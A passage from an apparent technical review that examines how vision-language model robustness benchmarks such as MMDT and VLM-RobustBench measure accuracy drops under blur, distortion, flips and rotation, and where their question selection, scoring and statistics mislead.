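
P(T = 1 | S = 1, S′ = 0) − P(T′ = 1 | S = 1, S′ = 0)

The drop on ordinary photographs is P(T = 1) − P(T′ = 1). It equals the drop measured in the test if the tested model's results are independent of the surrogate's, which is unlikely for models with similar encoders or training data. One of the seven tested models, LLaVA-Next, is closely related to one of the surrogates.

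Real models do more than guess, but they also change many answers for no good reason, as they did when Wani and colleagues shifted images sideways. Applied to those results, *MMDT*'s method would have kept the questions whose answers changed from right to wrong and discarded the almost equal number whose answers changed from wrong to right.

Selection also enlarges drops that have a real cause. Suppose blur destroys the necessary detail in 20 of 400 photographs and does not harm the others. A model that is right about 80% of the originals would fall to 76% on the full set, a drop of 4 points. If the tester kept only those 20 photographs and 20 others on which the surrogate failed by chance, the same model would fall from 80% to 40%, a drop ten times as large, although blur would still cause every additional error.

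### The surrogates before selection

Xu and colleagues also published the surrogates' results on the full set of questions, before selection. The surrogates' average drop over the four tasks ranged from 0.2 points (LLaVA on watercolours) to 9.6 points (Qwen-VL on zoom blur). The table compares the surrogates' mean drop on all questions with the seven tested models' mean drop on the selected questions.

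| Transformation | Surrogates, before selection | Tested models, after selection |
|---|---|---|
| Zoom blur | 6.0 points | 21.0 points |
| Van Gogh | 4.3 points | 14.6 points |
| Pixelation | 4.0 points | 12.9 points |
| Oil painting | 2.9 points | 7.9 points |
| Gaussian noise | 2.1 points | 5.9 points |
| Watercolour | 1.2 points | 5.0 points |

The drops on the chosen questions are roughly three to four times as large. This ratio doesn't directly measure the exaggeration, because the columns describe different models. But most of the tested models were stronger than the surrogates, so there is little reason to expect them to be three times as fragile on ordinary photographs.

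The transformations rank in the same order in both columns, so the finding that zoom blur does the most damage and watercolour the least doesn't depend on the selection. One would expect this if each set of chosen questions mixes real failures with chance ones, because a harsher transformation produces more real failures, which other models share.

Spatial questions about paintings help to separate real damage from chance failures. Restyling a photograph leaves most objects where they were, and before selection the surrogates lost only about 1 point on these questions, so most of the failures that the researchers kept must have been due to chance. The tested models lost only 1.5 points on the selected questions. Chance failures therefore apparently carried over very little to the tested models, at least for this task, and the larger drops elsewhere probably reflect mainly real damage that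 the selection concentrated.

The surrogates counted poorly even on unaltered images, with an accuracy of 10.25% for LLaVA, 8.75% for Qwen-VL and 4.75% for InstructBLIP. All their published scores are multiples of 0.25 percentage points, which suggests that the results come from 400 questions per task rather than the full 2,000. InstructBLIP would then have answered 19 counting questions correctly. If the researchers chose from these 400, they cannot have required all three surrogates to be right about the original image, because that would have left at most 19 counting questions for each transformation. The failure of one or two surrogates must then have been enough to select a question, which makes it easier for chance failures to be included.

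Counting also stood out before selection. Averaged over the three corruptions, the surrogates' relative drops were 35% to 45% for counting and 3% to 19% for the other tasks. Part of this gap arises because a correct counting answer required three correct numbers. If the three counts are equally hard and independent, the drop per number was about 13% to 18%. That is still well above the object recognition drops for LLaVA and InstructBLIP (3% and 5%), but no higher than the drop for Qwen-VL (19%).

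### Wrong answers from editor and judge

Leaving the official answers unchecked does more harm after this kind of selection. Suppose a surrogate is right about 300 original photographs, and the image editor changes the correct answer in 15 of them. If the surrogate describes those 15 edited pictures accurately, the judge counts 15 errors. If it also makes 30 real errors on the other edited pictures, the tester keeps 45 questions. A third of these have a wrong official answer, although the editor changed the correct answer in only 5% of the pictures. Any tested model that also describes those 15 pictures accurately will lose points for it.

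Mistakes by the Llama judge can affect the selection in the same way. If its list of acceptable answers for an object contains "wheelbarrow" but a surrogate answers "cart" for the blurred version, the judge may reject a reasonable answer. The question is then selected because the surrogate appears to have failed.

In scoring the tested models, purely random mistakes by the judge would shrink the drops. If the judge is wrong about a fraction e of correct answers and the same fraction of incorrect ones, a true accuracy a becomes

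a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = e + a(1 − 2e)

The measured absolute drop is therefore the true drop multiplied by 1 − 2e. For the misleading questions in the hallucination part, Xu and colleagues compared 100 automatic judgements with human ones and found 93% agreement. Those automatic judgements came from a search for words such as "no" and "not", a simpler method than using a language model as judge. The appendix on altered photographs gives no agreement rate for the Llama judge. If that judge also erred 7% of the time in both directions, the reported drops would be 14% too small. The judge's mistakes may also be unevenly spread, because models may hedge more when a picture is blurred, and a small judge could easily mark a cautious correct answer wrong.

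### Refusals

GPT-4V correctly answered none of the 40 counting questions about zoom-blurred photographs, compared with seven for the originals. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the model refusing to answer, which they observed especially under severe distortions and much less often in other models. Gemini 1.5 Pro also answered none of these questions correctly, down from ten with the originals.

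Scoring a refusal as an error makes sense for measuring how often users receive a correct answer, but it is misleading as a measure of counting ability. A model may decline to count blurred chairs because the picture lacks the necessary detail, and for many purposes a refusal is better than a confident wrong number. Xu and colleagues don't report the number of refusals, so readers can't calculate how many of GPT-4V's lost points came from wrong numbers.

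GPT-4V answered 6 of 80 counting questions correctly on the noisy and pixelated photographs together, compared with 15 of 80 for the originals, so refusals under zoom blur cannot explain its whole decline in counting. Some of those errors may also be refusals, but the researchers single out zoom blur as the case where refusals brought the score to zero.

### What 40 questions can establish

At an accuracy of 50%, the usual 95% confidence interval for 40 questions extends 15.5 percentage points to either side. The usual formula fails for GPT-4V's score of zero because it gives an interval of zero width. The Wilson interval, which Bowyer and colleagues recommend for small samples, runs from 0 to 8.8% for that score.

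For the drops, *MMDT* gives only totals, not the number of answers that changed in each direction, but the totals are enough to set a minimum for a convincing drop. If an alteration made no difference on average, a changed answer would be as likely to go from wrong to right as from right to wrong. The probability that all changes went in the same direction would then be 1 in 16 for five changes and 1 in 32 for six. A drop therefore needs a net loss of at least six questions, or 15 percentage points on 40 questions, to reach the conventional 5% threshold.

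GPT-4o answered at least six fewer questions correctly on altered pictures than on the originals in only 10 of the 24 combinations of task and transformation. In four of those, the drop was exactly six, so one more correct answer would have put it below the threshold. Some scores rose on altered pictures. CogVLM answered five more counting questions correctly on Van Gogh-style versions than on the originals, and Llama 3.2 answered four more on watercolour versions. The restyling probably didn't make counting easier, and changes of this size are unremarkable in samples of 48 and 30.

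Combining the three corruptions gives 120 questions per task and stronger evidence. GPT-4o's correct counting answers fell from 53 to 27. Even in the least favourable case, in which all 53 correct answers became wrong and 27 wrong ones became right, the drop would be unlikely to arise by chance. Its correct attribute answers fell from 77 to 68, but this drop misses the significance threshold if five or more answers changed from wrong to right. Both calculations treat the 120 questions as independent, which overstates the evidence if the same photographs appear under several corruptions.

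These margins apply only to the chosen questions. Choosing more questions in the same way would make the estimate more precise, but the drop would still be exaggerated.

### The findings that hold up

The results support a narrower conclusion than the one Xu and colleagues drew. Zoom blur and pixelation made these older models less accurate, while medium-strength Gaussian noise did much less harm. The models lost the largest share of their correct answers on counting, both before and after selection, partly because the task required three correct numbers. The evidence that attribute recognition is more fragile than object recognition is weak for corrupted photographs and uncertain for paintings.

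The size of the drops doesn't generalize to ordinary photographs. Before selection, the surrogate models lost an average of 3.4 points across all six transformations, which is probably a better guide to models of that period than GPT-4o's 10-point drop. The scores are also a poor basis for ranking models by robustness. For example, GPT-4o and CogVLM differ by less than half a point on the altered pictures, and their different relative drops depend on clean scores from questions chosen because other models answered them correctly.

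### Later use of the test set

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Misbehaviors of Large Vision-Language Models by Evidential Uncertainty Quantification*, tried to predict newer models' errors from the models' internal activations. They used Stable Diffusion 2, a text-to-image model, to generate new pictures from the captions in *MMDT*, rather than using its altered photographs. They then asked each model whether the caption matched the new picture, allowing only "yes" or "no" as an answer.

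| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| MoF-Models-7B | 73.1% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 45.6% |
| DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny | 34.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 27.2% |

These figures are not comparable with the original scores, because Huang and colleagues used different pictures and a different kind of question. They also report no clean accuracy from which to calculate a drop. By their description, the caption always counts as correct, so the right answer is always "yes". A model that said "yes" to everything would score 100%, and one that checked carefully could do much worse, because image generators often fail to follow their instructions. In another part of *MMDT*, Xu and colleagues had tested a slightly later version of Stable Diffusion, which drew the requested numbers of objects for only 26.6% of the counting prompts. Qwen2.5-VL's many "no" answers may often have been accurate.

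The same problem affects the main result of Huang and colleagues for these pictures. Their score for "ignorance", meaning a lack of supporting evidence in the model's activations, ranked a wrong answer above a right one about 95% of the time on average. But if every right answer is "yes" and every wrong answer is "no", a score that only distinguishes the two words would do just as well.

*VMDT*, a 2025 follow-up for video models, tests 19 video-to-text models on safety, hallucination, fairness, privacy and adversarial robustness, but not on robustness to out-of-distribution inputs. Newer models have undergone corruption tests of a different design. *VLM-RobustBench* samples 20% of each of two existing benchmarks, balanced by subject or question type, without using a surrogate model's failures to choose questions. The sample contains 532 questions from MMMU-Pro and 869 from MMBench, a general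 test of perception and reasoning.

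## VLM-RobustBench: 133 distortion settings applied to eleven models

In March 2026 Rohit Saxena, Alessandro Suglia and Pasquale Minervini published *VLM-RobustBench*, a much broader test of newer models. They applied 42 distortions at three strengths (low, middle and high) and seven on-off changes, such as flipping the picture or inverting its colours, for a total of 133 settings. They concluded that current models tolerate noise, darkness and compression but are fragile when an alteration disturbs a picture's spatial structure. The evidence for this is mixed, because the most harmful alteration may have removed most of the picture and the flips changed some of the correct answers.

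Nine of the eleven models answered directly, with a single letter: three from the Qwen3-VL family, three from InternVL3.5 (Shanghai AI Laboratory), two from Molmo2 (the Allen Institute for AI) and Google's Gemma 3. The other two are "Thinking" versions of Qwen3-VL, which write out their reasoning first. All eleven are open models with 4 to 30 billion parameters. The later conference version of *VLM-RobustBench* covers 15 models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, and reports the same headline drops.

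The published percentages fit samples of 853 MMBench and 324 MMMU-Pro questions, not the stated 869 and 532, so some questions seem to have been left out of the scoring. For example, Qwen3-VL-4B scored 31.5% on the unaltered MMMU-Pro pictures, which matches 102 correct answers out of 324. Out of 532, 167 correct answers would give 31.4% and 168 would give 31.6%. With 324 questions, the margin of error on a typical drop in one model's score is about 3 points either way, so many of the smaller MMMU-Pro results could be due to chance.

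### Measuring a drop against the value of the picture

To allow for the language prior, the researchers also tested the models with no image. They define visual gain as the difference this makes, and relative corruption error as the share of the visual gain that an alteration removes:

visual gain = clean accuracy − accuracy without images

relative corruption error = (absolute drop ÷ visual gain) × 100%

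Qwen3-VL-8B had a clean accuracy of 90.2% on MMBench and a visual gain of 48.2 points, so it scored 42.0% without pictures. In its worst setting it lost 30.2 points but still scored 60.0%. The ordinary relative drop is 30.2 ÷ 90.2, or about 33%. The relative corruption error is 30.2 ÷ 48.2, or about 63%, which means the model lost nearly two thirds of the benefit of having a picture.

This measure works less well on MMMU-Pro, where the average visual gain is only 11.9 points, compared with 46.7 on MMBench. Qwen3-VL-4B gained just 7.1 points from the MMMU-Pro pictures, or 23 questions out of 324. Two distortions each lowered its score by 7.4 points, or 24 questions. VLM-RobustBench calls these distortions "truly adversarial" because their relative corruption error exceeds 100%, but they pass that threshold by only one question. The same model's relative corruption error across all settings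 averages −6.8%, meaning that it answered one or two more questions correctly with altered pictures than with the originals, on average.

A small drop can also mean that a model wasn't using the picture. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that blur lowered accuracy on the relabelled POPE questions from 92.7% to 56.8%. On the questions where the models' answers never changed, accuracy stayed at 93.3%, even when the blur had made object outlines indistinguishable. Those answers look robust because the models evidently didn't need the detail that the blur removed. The same could be true of many MMMU-Pro answers.

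To compare models with each other, the researchers use mean corruption error, adapted from ImageNet-C. For each type of alteration c, they add up a model's error rates E over the strengths s and divide by the same sum for a reference model:

CE_c = Σ_s E_model(c, s) ÷ Σ_s E_reference(c, s)

The mean corruption error is the average of CE_c over all 49 types, and lower is better. On MMBench the reference is Gemma 3, which had the lowest clean accuracy. Under the upsampling alteration, Qwen3-VL-8B's error rates at the three strengths were 11.6%, 24.0% and 40.0%, a total of 75.6. Gemma's were 17.2%, 29.9% and 46.8%, a total of 93.9. Qwen3-VL-8B's CE_c for upsampling is the ratio of these totals, about 81%, and its average over all 49 types is 70.8%.

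Most of that advantage already exists on clean images, where Qwen3-VL-8B's error rate was 9.8% and Gemma's was 14.7%, a ratio of 67%. Each model's mean corruption error on MMBench is within about 7 points of its own clean ratio to Gemma, so the ranking mainly reflects overall accuracy.

### Answers lost and gained

VLM-RobustBench also splits each accuracy drop into harmful flips (right to wrong) and helpful flips (wrong to right). When Qwen3-VL-8B lost 30.2 points to upsampling, 32.4% of all answers went from right to wrong, so about 2.2% must have gone from wrong to right. Few helpful flips offset the harmful ones, so the drop reflects real damage.

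Mild distortions came much closer than strong ones to correcting as many answers as they spoiled. On MMBench, mild distortions changed an average of 1.8% of answers from right to wrong and 1.1% from wrong to right, while strong ones changed 6.3% from right to wrong and 1.8% from wrong to right. The gap under strong distortions was smaller on MMMU-Pro, where 4.5% of answers went from right to wrong and 2.8% from wrong to right.

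VLM-RobustBench reports an average of 12.3% harmful changes for the seven on-off alterations on MMBench, but this is probably a mistake. Its figures for the individual alterations average 6.8%, and only that lower number fits the measured drop of about 5 points.

### Which alterations did the damage

Most of the 133 settings did little harm. On MMBench, about 80% of the combinations of model and mild distortion lowered the score by one point or less, and Qwen3-VL-8B's score fell by about 2.5 points on average across all settings. The table shows some notable alterations, with drops in percentage points averaged over the nine models that answered directly.

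| Alteration | MMBench | MMMU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Upsampling, high | 30.7 | 8.7 |
| Elastic warping, high | 25.3 | 8.6 |
| Zoom blur, high | 11.7 | 9.0 |
| Vertical flip | 10.3 | 4.2 |
| Colour inversion | 10.1 | 1.4 |
| Glass blur, low | 8.1 | 5.5 |
| Horizontal flip | 6.9 | 3.6 |
| Greyscale | 3.2 | 0.4 |
| Swapped colour channels | 3.2 | 0.0 |

The largest drop was 33.9 points, for Molmo2-8B under upsampling. By contrast, JPEG compression at quality 20, which leaves obvious blocks in a picture, lowered the Qwen and InternVL models' scores by less than one point on average.

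Image style had the largest average drop of any MMBench category, at 5.3 points, slightly more than attribute comparison. If a question asks whether a picture is a photograph or a drawing, an alteration that reduces it to a few flat colours may change the correct answer. Part of the image style drop could therefore be a scoring error.

### Visible severity and difficulty

In VLM-RobustBench, mild glass blur, which many people would barely notice, lowered MMBench scores by 8.1 points. Severe darkening, which makes a picture look almost black, lowered them by only 1.6.

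The darkening figure is uncertain because another table gives a drop of 4.0 points for the Qwen models alone. The 4.0 must be wrong or describe something else, since only about 3.1% of those models' answers went from right to wrong, and the net drop can't be larger than that. The comparison with glass blur holds either way.

The darkest setting multiplies brightness by 0.1. If the program stores the result in the usual 8-bit format, about 26 of the 256 levels of each colour remain, and every edge stays in place. A person sees very little on a normal screen, but the numbers the model receives still contain most of the information.

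In 30.2% of cases on MMBench and 56.1% on MMMU-Pro, a distortion did not become steadily more harmful from low to middle to high severity. VLM-RobustBench concludes that visible severity predicts difficulty poorly.

Chance could account for most of these cases. If a distortion has no effect, its three scores differ only by chance and will fall out of the expected order five times out of six. A rate of 30% would arise if 36% of the distortions were harmless at every strength and the rest behaved as expected, and a rate of 56% would arise if 67% were harmless. Harmless distortions were common. Even at high strength, 25% of model-distortion combinations on MMBench and 50% on MMMU-Pro lowered the score by one point or less.

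Glass blur is a real exception. It lowered MMBench scores by an average of 8.1 points at low strength and about 5.7 at high strength, and all four model families did better at high strength.

### What glass blur and upsampling do to the pixels

Hendrycks and Dietterich's original glass blur smooths the picture, swaps nearby pixels at random and then smooths it again. Higher severities generally swap pixels over longer distances. The settings listed for *VLM-RobustBench* vary only the width of the smoothing (0.5, 0.9 and 1.3). If the swaps are the same at all three strengths, the "high" version blends the scrambled pixels more thoroughly, which might make the picture easier to interpret. The odd order would then come from how the researchers defined severity.

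Two other results fit this explanation. Plain Gaussian blur with a radius of 0.5 pixels was not among any model's five most harmful mild distortions, so the swapping probably causes the harm. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), captions became worse as glass blur increased. Models described a vase of flowers on a table at level 1, but by level 4 two of them mentioned only a room or a window. This second result is only weak support because it comes from one photograph and a different set of models.

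Mild glass blur does not remove large objects, though it may make small letters and thin lines unreadable. Most of the official answers should therefore still be correct.

Upsampling by factors of 1.5, 3 and 6 lowered MMBench scores by an average of 3.2, 15.7 and 30.7 points. These drops are harder to understand because the settings are listed with the note "interpolation", which means filling in new pixels between the old ones and shouldn't remove anything from the picture.

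Gemma 3's 32.1-point drop is especially puzzling because the model's input size is fixed. A picture that had only been enlarged would shrink again and end up almost unchanged. Yet Gemma lost about as many points as the Qwen models, which can take larger inputs.

A longer sequence of visual tokens doesn't seem to be the cause either. In *Res-Bench*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) padded small pictures with blank pixels, which gives the model more tokens but no more information. Accuracy changed by −1.1 to +2.1 points. When they enlarged the pictures with an AI tool that fills in plausible detail, accuracy rose by about 3 points.

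The most likely explanation is that the program enlarges each picture and then crops it back to its original size. A factor of 6 would then leave one thirty-sixth of the picture, less than 3%. The settings don't mention a crop, so this is only an inference, but it fits the drops in every family. It also fits *The Illusion of Grounding* (2026), in which four other models handled moderate blur but failed on small crops. The program might instead shrink each picture before enlarging it, which would destroy detail, but reducing pictures to 15% of their size in the separate downsampling test lowered scores by only about 7 points.

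If upsampling does crop the image, the result is weak evidence of how fragile the models are, because the crop can remove the object needed to answer the question. VLM-RobustBench attributes 38 of the 58 drops above 10 points on MMBench (65.5%) to spatial changes and resampling. Upsampling accounts for 18 of those 38. Without it, the share would be 20 of 40, or 50%.

### Flipped pictures and inverted colours

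VLM-RobustBench kept the official answers fixed for every alteration, including flips. A model that correctly describes a flipped picture therefore loses points on questions about "left" and "right" after a horizontal flip, and about "above" and "below" after a vertical one.

The published results aren't broken down by type of question, so it's unclear how many of the flip errors arose in this way. By a rough calculation, the entire 6.9-point drop from horizontal flips could be explained if flipping reversed the correct answer to about 8% of the questions. This assumes that a model is about 90% accurate and understands mirrored pictures equally well, in which case each percentage point of such questions adds about 0.9 points to the drop.

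Mirroring also makes text hard to read. Most objects and scenes look just as natural when mirrored, so reversed answers and unreadable text could well account for most of that drop.

Vertical flips lower scores by 10.3 points. The researchers take this as a sign that the models strongly expect pictures to be a particular way up. That is plausible, since upside-down scenes are much rarer in photographs than mirrored ones, but part of the drop comes from upside-down text and from questions whose correct answers are reversed by the flip. Correcting the official answers for the flipped pictures would separate these causes. Developers who add flips to the training data, as the researchers suggest, would need to make the same correction.

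Colour inversion has a similar problem. It turns a red apple cyan and a black cat white, so answers that name a colour are no longer correct. Swapping the colour channels also changes most colours, but it lowered scores by only 3.2 points, compared with 10.1 for inversion. Wrong colour answers therefore probably explain less than half of the drop from inversion, although inversion, unlike a channel swap, also changes black and white. The rest may come from the reversed light and shadow, which make the image look unfamiliar.

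### Are disturbed patches to blame?

VLM-RobustBench attributes the heavy damage from spatial changes to the way vision encoders process images in patches. During training, an encoder learns to turn typical patches into useful vectors. Glass blur and elastic warping rearrange pixels within patches and across their borders, so the resulting vectors may be unlike any the rest of the model has learned to use. Darkening, noise and compression leave the pixels in place, so the vectors should stay closer to normal.

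They present this as a hypothesis, and their results support it only in part. In its favour, elastic warping and glass blur are among the most harmful alterations, while strong compression has almost no effect. But colour inversion moves no pixels and still lowers scores by 10.1 points. Solarising, which inverts only the brighter parts of a picture, lowers them by about 10 points at high strength. Rotation disturbs the contents of patches, but a 30-degree rotation was not among any model's five most harmful strong distortions on MMBench. Upsampling is the most harmful distortion, but its effect may come from missing content.

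A simpler version of the idea fits more of the results. Models may struggle with pictures whose local patterns are unlike those in their training data, whether the pixels have moved or changed colour. Photographic negatives and scrambled pixels are rare online, while dark and heavily compressed photographs are common. This explanation doesn't depend on patches, so an encoder without them could have the same weakness.

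Differences in how models handle image size may also help explain the results. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) proposes that models with flexible input sizes may partly compensate for blur, while encoders with a fixed size lose fine detail more easily. In *VLM-RobustBench*, mild glass blur lowered the Qwen models' scores by 7.0 points on average, compared with 9.8 for InternVL and 10.7 for Gemma, which is consistent with this proposal. But these families also differ in their training data and encoders, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of input size.

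VLM-RobustBench measures only the models' answers, not their internal vectors, so it can't show whether the patch vectors became less useful. A direct test could swap pixels only within patches in one set of pictures and move whole patches in another, with pixels moving the same average distance in both. If the contents of the patches matter most, the swaps within patches should do more harm.

### Model size and written reasoning

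Larger models were not reliably more robust. VLM-RobustBench defines a severe failure as a loss of more than 10% of a model's clean accuracy. On MMBench, Qwen3-VL-4B and its 30-billion-parameter version each had severe failures in 3.8% of the settings, compared with 9.0% for InternVL3.5-14B and 8.3% for the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3.

Differences between families were clearer. Strong shot noise, a grain like that of photographs taken in poor light, lowered Gemma's score by 12.9 points and InternVL's by 12.4, but Qwen's by only 5.1 and Molmo2's by 5.6. Within each family, the average drop on MMBench shrank slightly as models grew, but two or three models per family are too few to establish a trend. The 30-billion-parameter Qwen model uses only about 3 billion parameters at a time, which makes its size hard to compare with the others.

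VLM-RobustBench also tests whether written reasoning helps a model compensate for image distortion. Two Qwen models were asked to think step by step, and their separately trained Thinking versions were tested as well. The table gives accuracy on undistorted images, in per cent, and the average drop across all 133 settings, in percentage points. The drops for direct answers are calculated from the published visual gains and relative corruption errors.

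| Model and mode | MMBench, clean | Drop | MMMU-Pro, clean | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B, direct | 88.4 | 1.9 | 31.5 | −0.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, step by step | 86.9 | 2.5 | 32.1 | 1.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking | 89.3 | 1.8 | 43.5 | 2.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, direct | 90.2 | 2.5 | 35.2 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, step by step | 89.6 | 3.2 | 42.0 | 3.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 91.1 | 3.0 | 50.0 | 3.8 |

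Reasoning made little difference on MMBench. On MMMU-Pro, it considerably raised most scores on clean images but also increased the drops when images were altered. The larger Thinking model still scored higher on altered images, averaging about 46% compared with about 35% for direct answers.

That advantage disappeared in the worst settings. Under upsampling, the larger Thinking model fell 23.1 points to 26.9%, while the model that answered directly scored 26.2% in its own worst setting. This may be because good reasoning about an exam question needs details from the picture, so a model that reasons well loses more when they are missing. Scores without images would help test this, but VLM-RobustBench reports none for the reasoning modes. The Thinking models also choose their words partly at random, which adds some noise to their results.

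### Where other corruption tests differ

Ordinary blur looks far more harmful in an earlier test. In *Demystifying the Visual Quality Paradox in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Xing, Guo and colleagues (2025) applied noise, motion blur, defocus blur, snow and fog to pictures from several question sets. On TextVQA, which asks about writing in photographs, defocus blur lowered Qwen2.5-VL-3B's score from 77.9% to 54.2%, motion blur to 61.4%, and fog only to 73.7%. On MMBench, neither kind of blur was among any model's five most harmful strong distortions.

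The two results are compatible because the tasks differ. Blur that leaves a bus easy to recognise can make the number on its front unreadable. The blur settings and models also differed, so the size of the gap means little. *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models Against Image Corruptions* (Qiu et al., 2025) introduces a benchmark designed to measure such differences between tasks, covering 40 types of corruption and 34 abilities.

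Xing and colleagues also found that some scores rose on degraded pictures. On MathVista, a set of mathematical questions about pictures, an older LLaVA model improved from 26.5% to 30.7% when they added fog. They suggest that degradation can make a model concentrate on the important parts of a picture, and they found that another LLaVA model's attention became more concentrated. But a model whose attention is more concentrated hasn't necessarily understood more. Both LLaVA models scored below 27% on the clean MathVista pictures, so they may have made little use of the pictures. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which scored 61.6% on the clean pictures, didn't improve under any of the five degradations.

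## Rotated and rescaled images

Blur and noise destroy detail, but rotating a photograph by 90 degrees only moves it. A rotated photograph of four apples keeps every pixel, so any question that had an answer before the rotation still has one afterwards. The rotation changes the answers to some questions but not others, and a model needs to handle both cases.

Invariance means that an output stays the same when the image changes. For a model's answer f, an image x and a rotation T:

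f(T(x)) = f(x)

The number of apples should be invariant. Equivariance means that an output changes along with the image, by a fixed rule T′. For a vision encoder E:

E(T(x)) = T′(E(x))

If a cup is to the left of some apples, rotating the image a quarter turn clockwise puts the cup above them, so an equivariant description changes from "left of" to "above".

A vision-language model's visual tokens must change when an image is rotated, even though its answers about number and colour must stay the same. If the encoder were fully invariant to rotation, it would produce the same tokens for an upright photograph and an upside-down one, and the language model would have to give the same answer to "Which way up is this photograph?" for both.

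### Which way up?

In *RotBench*, Niu, Cho and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could identify how far a photograph had been rotated, using 350 photographs. They excluded pictures that look much the same from every side, such as a table seen from above. They rotated each photograph counter-clockwise by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, and the model chose among the four angles. The table gives accuracy in per cent on the 50 photographs that people also judged.

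| | Upright | 90° | 180° | 270° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 99 | 99 | 99 | 97 |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 41 | 81 | 59 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 50 | 72 | 40 |
| o3 | 100 | 45 | 70 | 48 |
| GPT-4o | 87 | 65 | 85 | 21 |

GPT-5's scores on the two sideways positions average 50%, which is what a model would get if it always detected that a photograph was sideways but picked the direction at random. GPT-4o instead favors counter-clockwise. When the only options were clockwise and counter-clockwise, it answered "counter-clockwise" for 248 of 300 counter-clockwise pictures and 259 of 300 clockwise ones.

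*Rotated, but How Far?* (2026) reports a similar gap for objects rotated between two pictures. Nine open models detected the rotation 84.2% of the time on average, but scored 37 to 39% when judging its size, where chance is 33%.

Niu and colleagues fine-tuned a small Qwen model on the task with 1,000 other photographs, and its accuracy on upside-down pictures rose from 5% to about 80%. On sideways pictures, however, each gain in accuracy for one direction came with a loss for the other. A voting method did better. It rotates the photograph by four further angles, asks the model about each version, subtracts the added angle from each answer and takes the majority result. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy at 270 degrees from 21% to 86%, but required four queries per picture.

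### Matching letters, sketches and photographs

Another way to test rotation is to show a model two pictures and ask whether turning the first would give the second. Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*, did this with pictures that carry different amounts of meaning:

- 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 scripts in the Omniglot collection, from Greek to Glagolitic and Braille
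- 52 printed and 52 handwritten English letters
- 800 photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of seven kinds of subject, such as dogs and guitars

The second picture was a transformed copy of the first in half the pairs and of a different picture in the other half, so guessing would score 50%.

On identical pairs, all six models scored at least 99% for English letters, and five scored above 96% for Omniglot. In the scale task, the second character was shrunk to between 10% and 90% of its size on a white background. Accuracy stayed above 95% for English letters but fell to between 74% and 83% for Omniglot. The two models with published results for each size did worse on Omniglot at every size, so lost detail doesn't explain this difference.

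Rotation was harder. The table gives accuracy in per cent for turns of 10 to 90 degrees.

| Pictures | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen3-VL-30B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 98.9 | 94.7 | 82.1 | 52.1 |
| Sketches of objects | 95.6 | 90.3 | 76.0 | 52.7 |
| Printed English letters | 74.3 | 89.3 | 65.8 | 50.1 |
| Handwritten English letters | 67.8 | 68.3 | 56.0 | 50.0 |
| Omniglot characters | 75.6 | 76.9 | 56.6 | 51.0 |

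Nine people who judged 60 pairs of characters from five scripts made no mistakes and took less than three seconds per pair on average.

Qiu and colleagues infer that the models match images more by meaning than by shape. On this view, a model matches the two photographs because it recognises a dog in both. It has no name for an unfamiliar character, so it has to compare curves and angles, which it does badly.

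### Other explanations for the gap

The results on English letters count against this inference. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both did worse on handwritten English than on Omniglot, although they surely know the Latin alphabet better than Glagolitic. The test used only 52 handwritten letters, each at nine angles, so the real margin of error is wider than the published three points. If the nine versions of a letter counted as a single observation, the margin would triple to 9 or 10 points, and the gaps of 8 and 9 points between handwritten English and Omniglot could be due to chance. Still, if the inference were right, both models should have done clearly better on handwritten English, and neither did. GPT-5.2 also did no better on printed English than on Omniglot.

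Photographs differ from characters in visual detail as well as meaning. They contain colours, textures and backgrounds, which a model could match without naming anything or comparing shapes. Photographs of colourful but meaningless textures would separate the two explanations. If models matched those as well as they match photographs of dogs, visual detail would matter more than meaning.

Many of the errors occur because the models tend to answer "no". Qwen3-VL-8B rejected almost every pair, which gives an accuracy of 50% regardless of what the model can see. Qiu and colleagues tested this by asking Qwen2.5-VL-32B to choose between two statements, one saying that the pictures show the same character with one of them rotated, and the other saying that they show different characters. The model then recognised 81% of matching pairs of printed letters, up from 6%, and still rejected every non-matching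 pair. It could evidently already compare rotated letters, but the first wording hid this ability. On Omniglot, the new wording mostly replaced false rejections with false acceptances. The model accepted 89% of matching pairs but rejected only 39% of non-matching pairs.

Examples had a similar effect on GPT-5.2. After one matching and one non-matching example, it accepted 85% of matching pairs in Malayalam script, up from 34%, while its rejection of non-matching pairs fell from 94% to 91%. For Braille, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. The increase in GPT-5.2's false matches was small compared with the improvement, although Qiu and colleagues present such gains as limited because false matches also increase.

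Their best evidence for the role of meaning comes from fine-tuning Qwen2.5-VL-7B on sketches with captions such as "The image shows a sketch of a dog". The training examples included no rotation and the vision encoder stayed fixed, yet recognition of matching rotated sketches rose from 13% to 82%, with no false matches. The captions may have helped the language model use the shapes, as the researchers suggest, but they may also have made it more likely to answer "yes" about sketches it could already distinguish.

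Gemini 2.5 Pro provides the strongest evidence of a real weakness with bare shapes. Its accuracy varied by less than 4 points across three wordings, and the two examples helped it little or not at all with most of the scripts. The results show that these models compare photographs much better than line characters, but they don't establish that the missing meaning is the cause.

### Does the encoder lose the angle?

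Evidence suggests that vision encoders retain information about orientation, even though developers train many of them to match pictures with captions. Qiu and colleagues trained a linear classifier on each encoder's vectors for a character and its rotated copy. The classifier chose the right angle out of nine between 78% and 93% of the time, depending on the encoder, compared with 11% by chance. It saw only matching pairs, so this doesn't show that the vectors are enough to tell a match from a mismatch.

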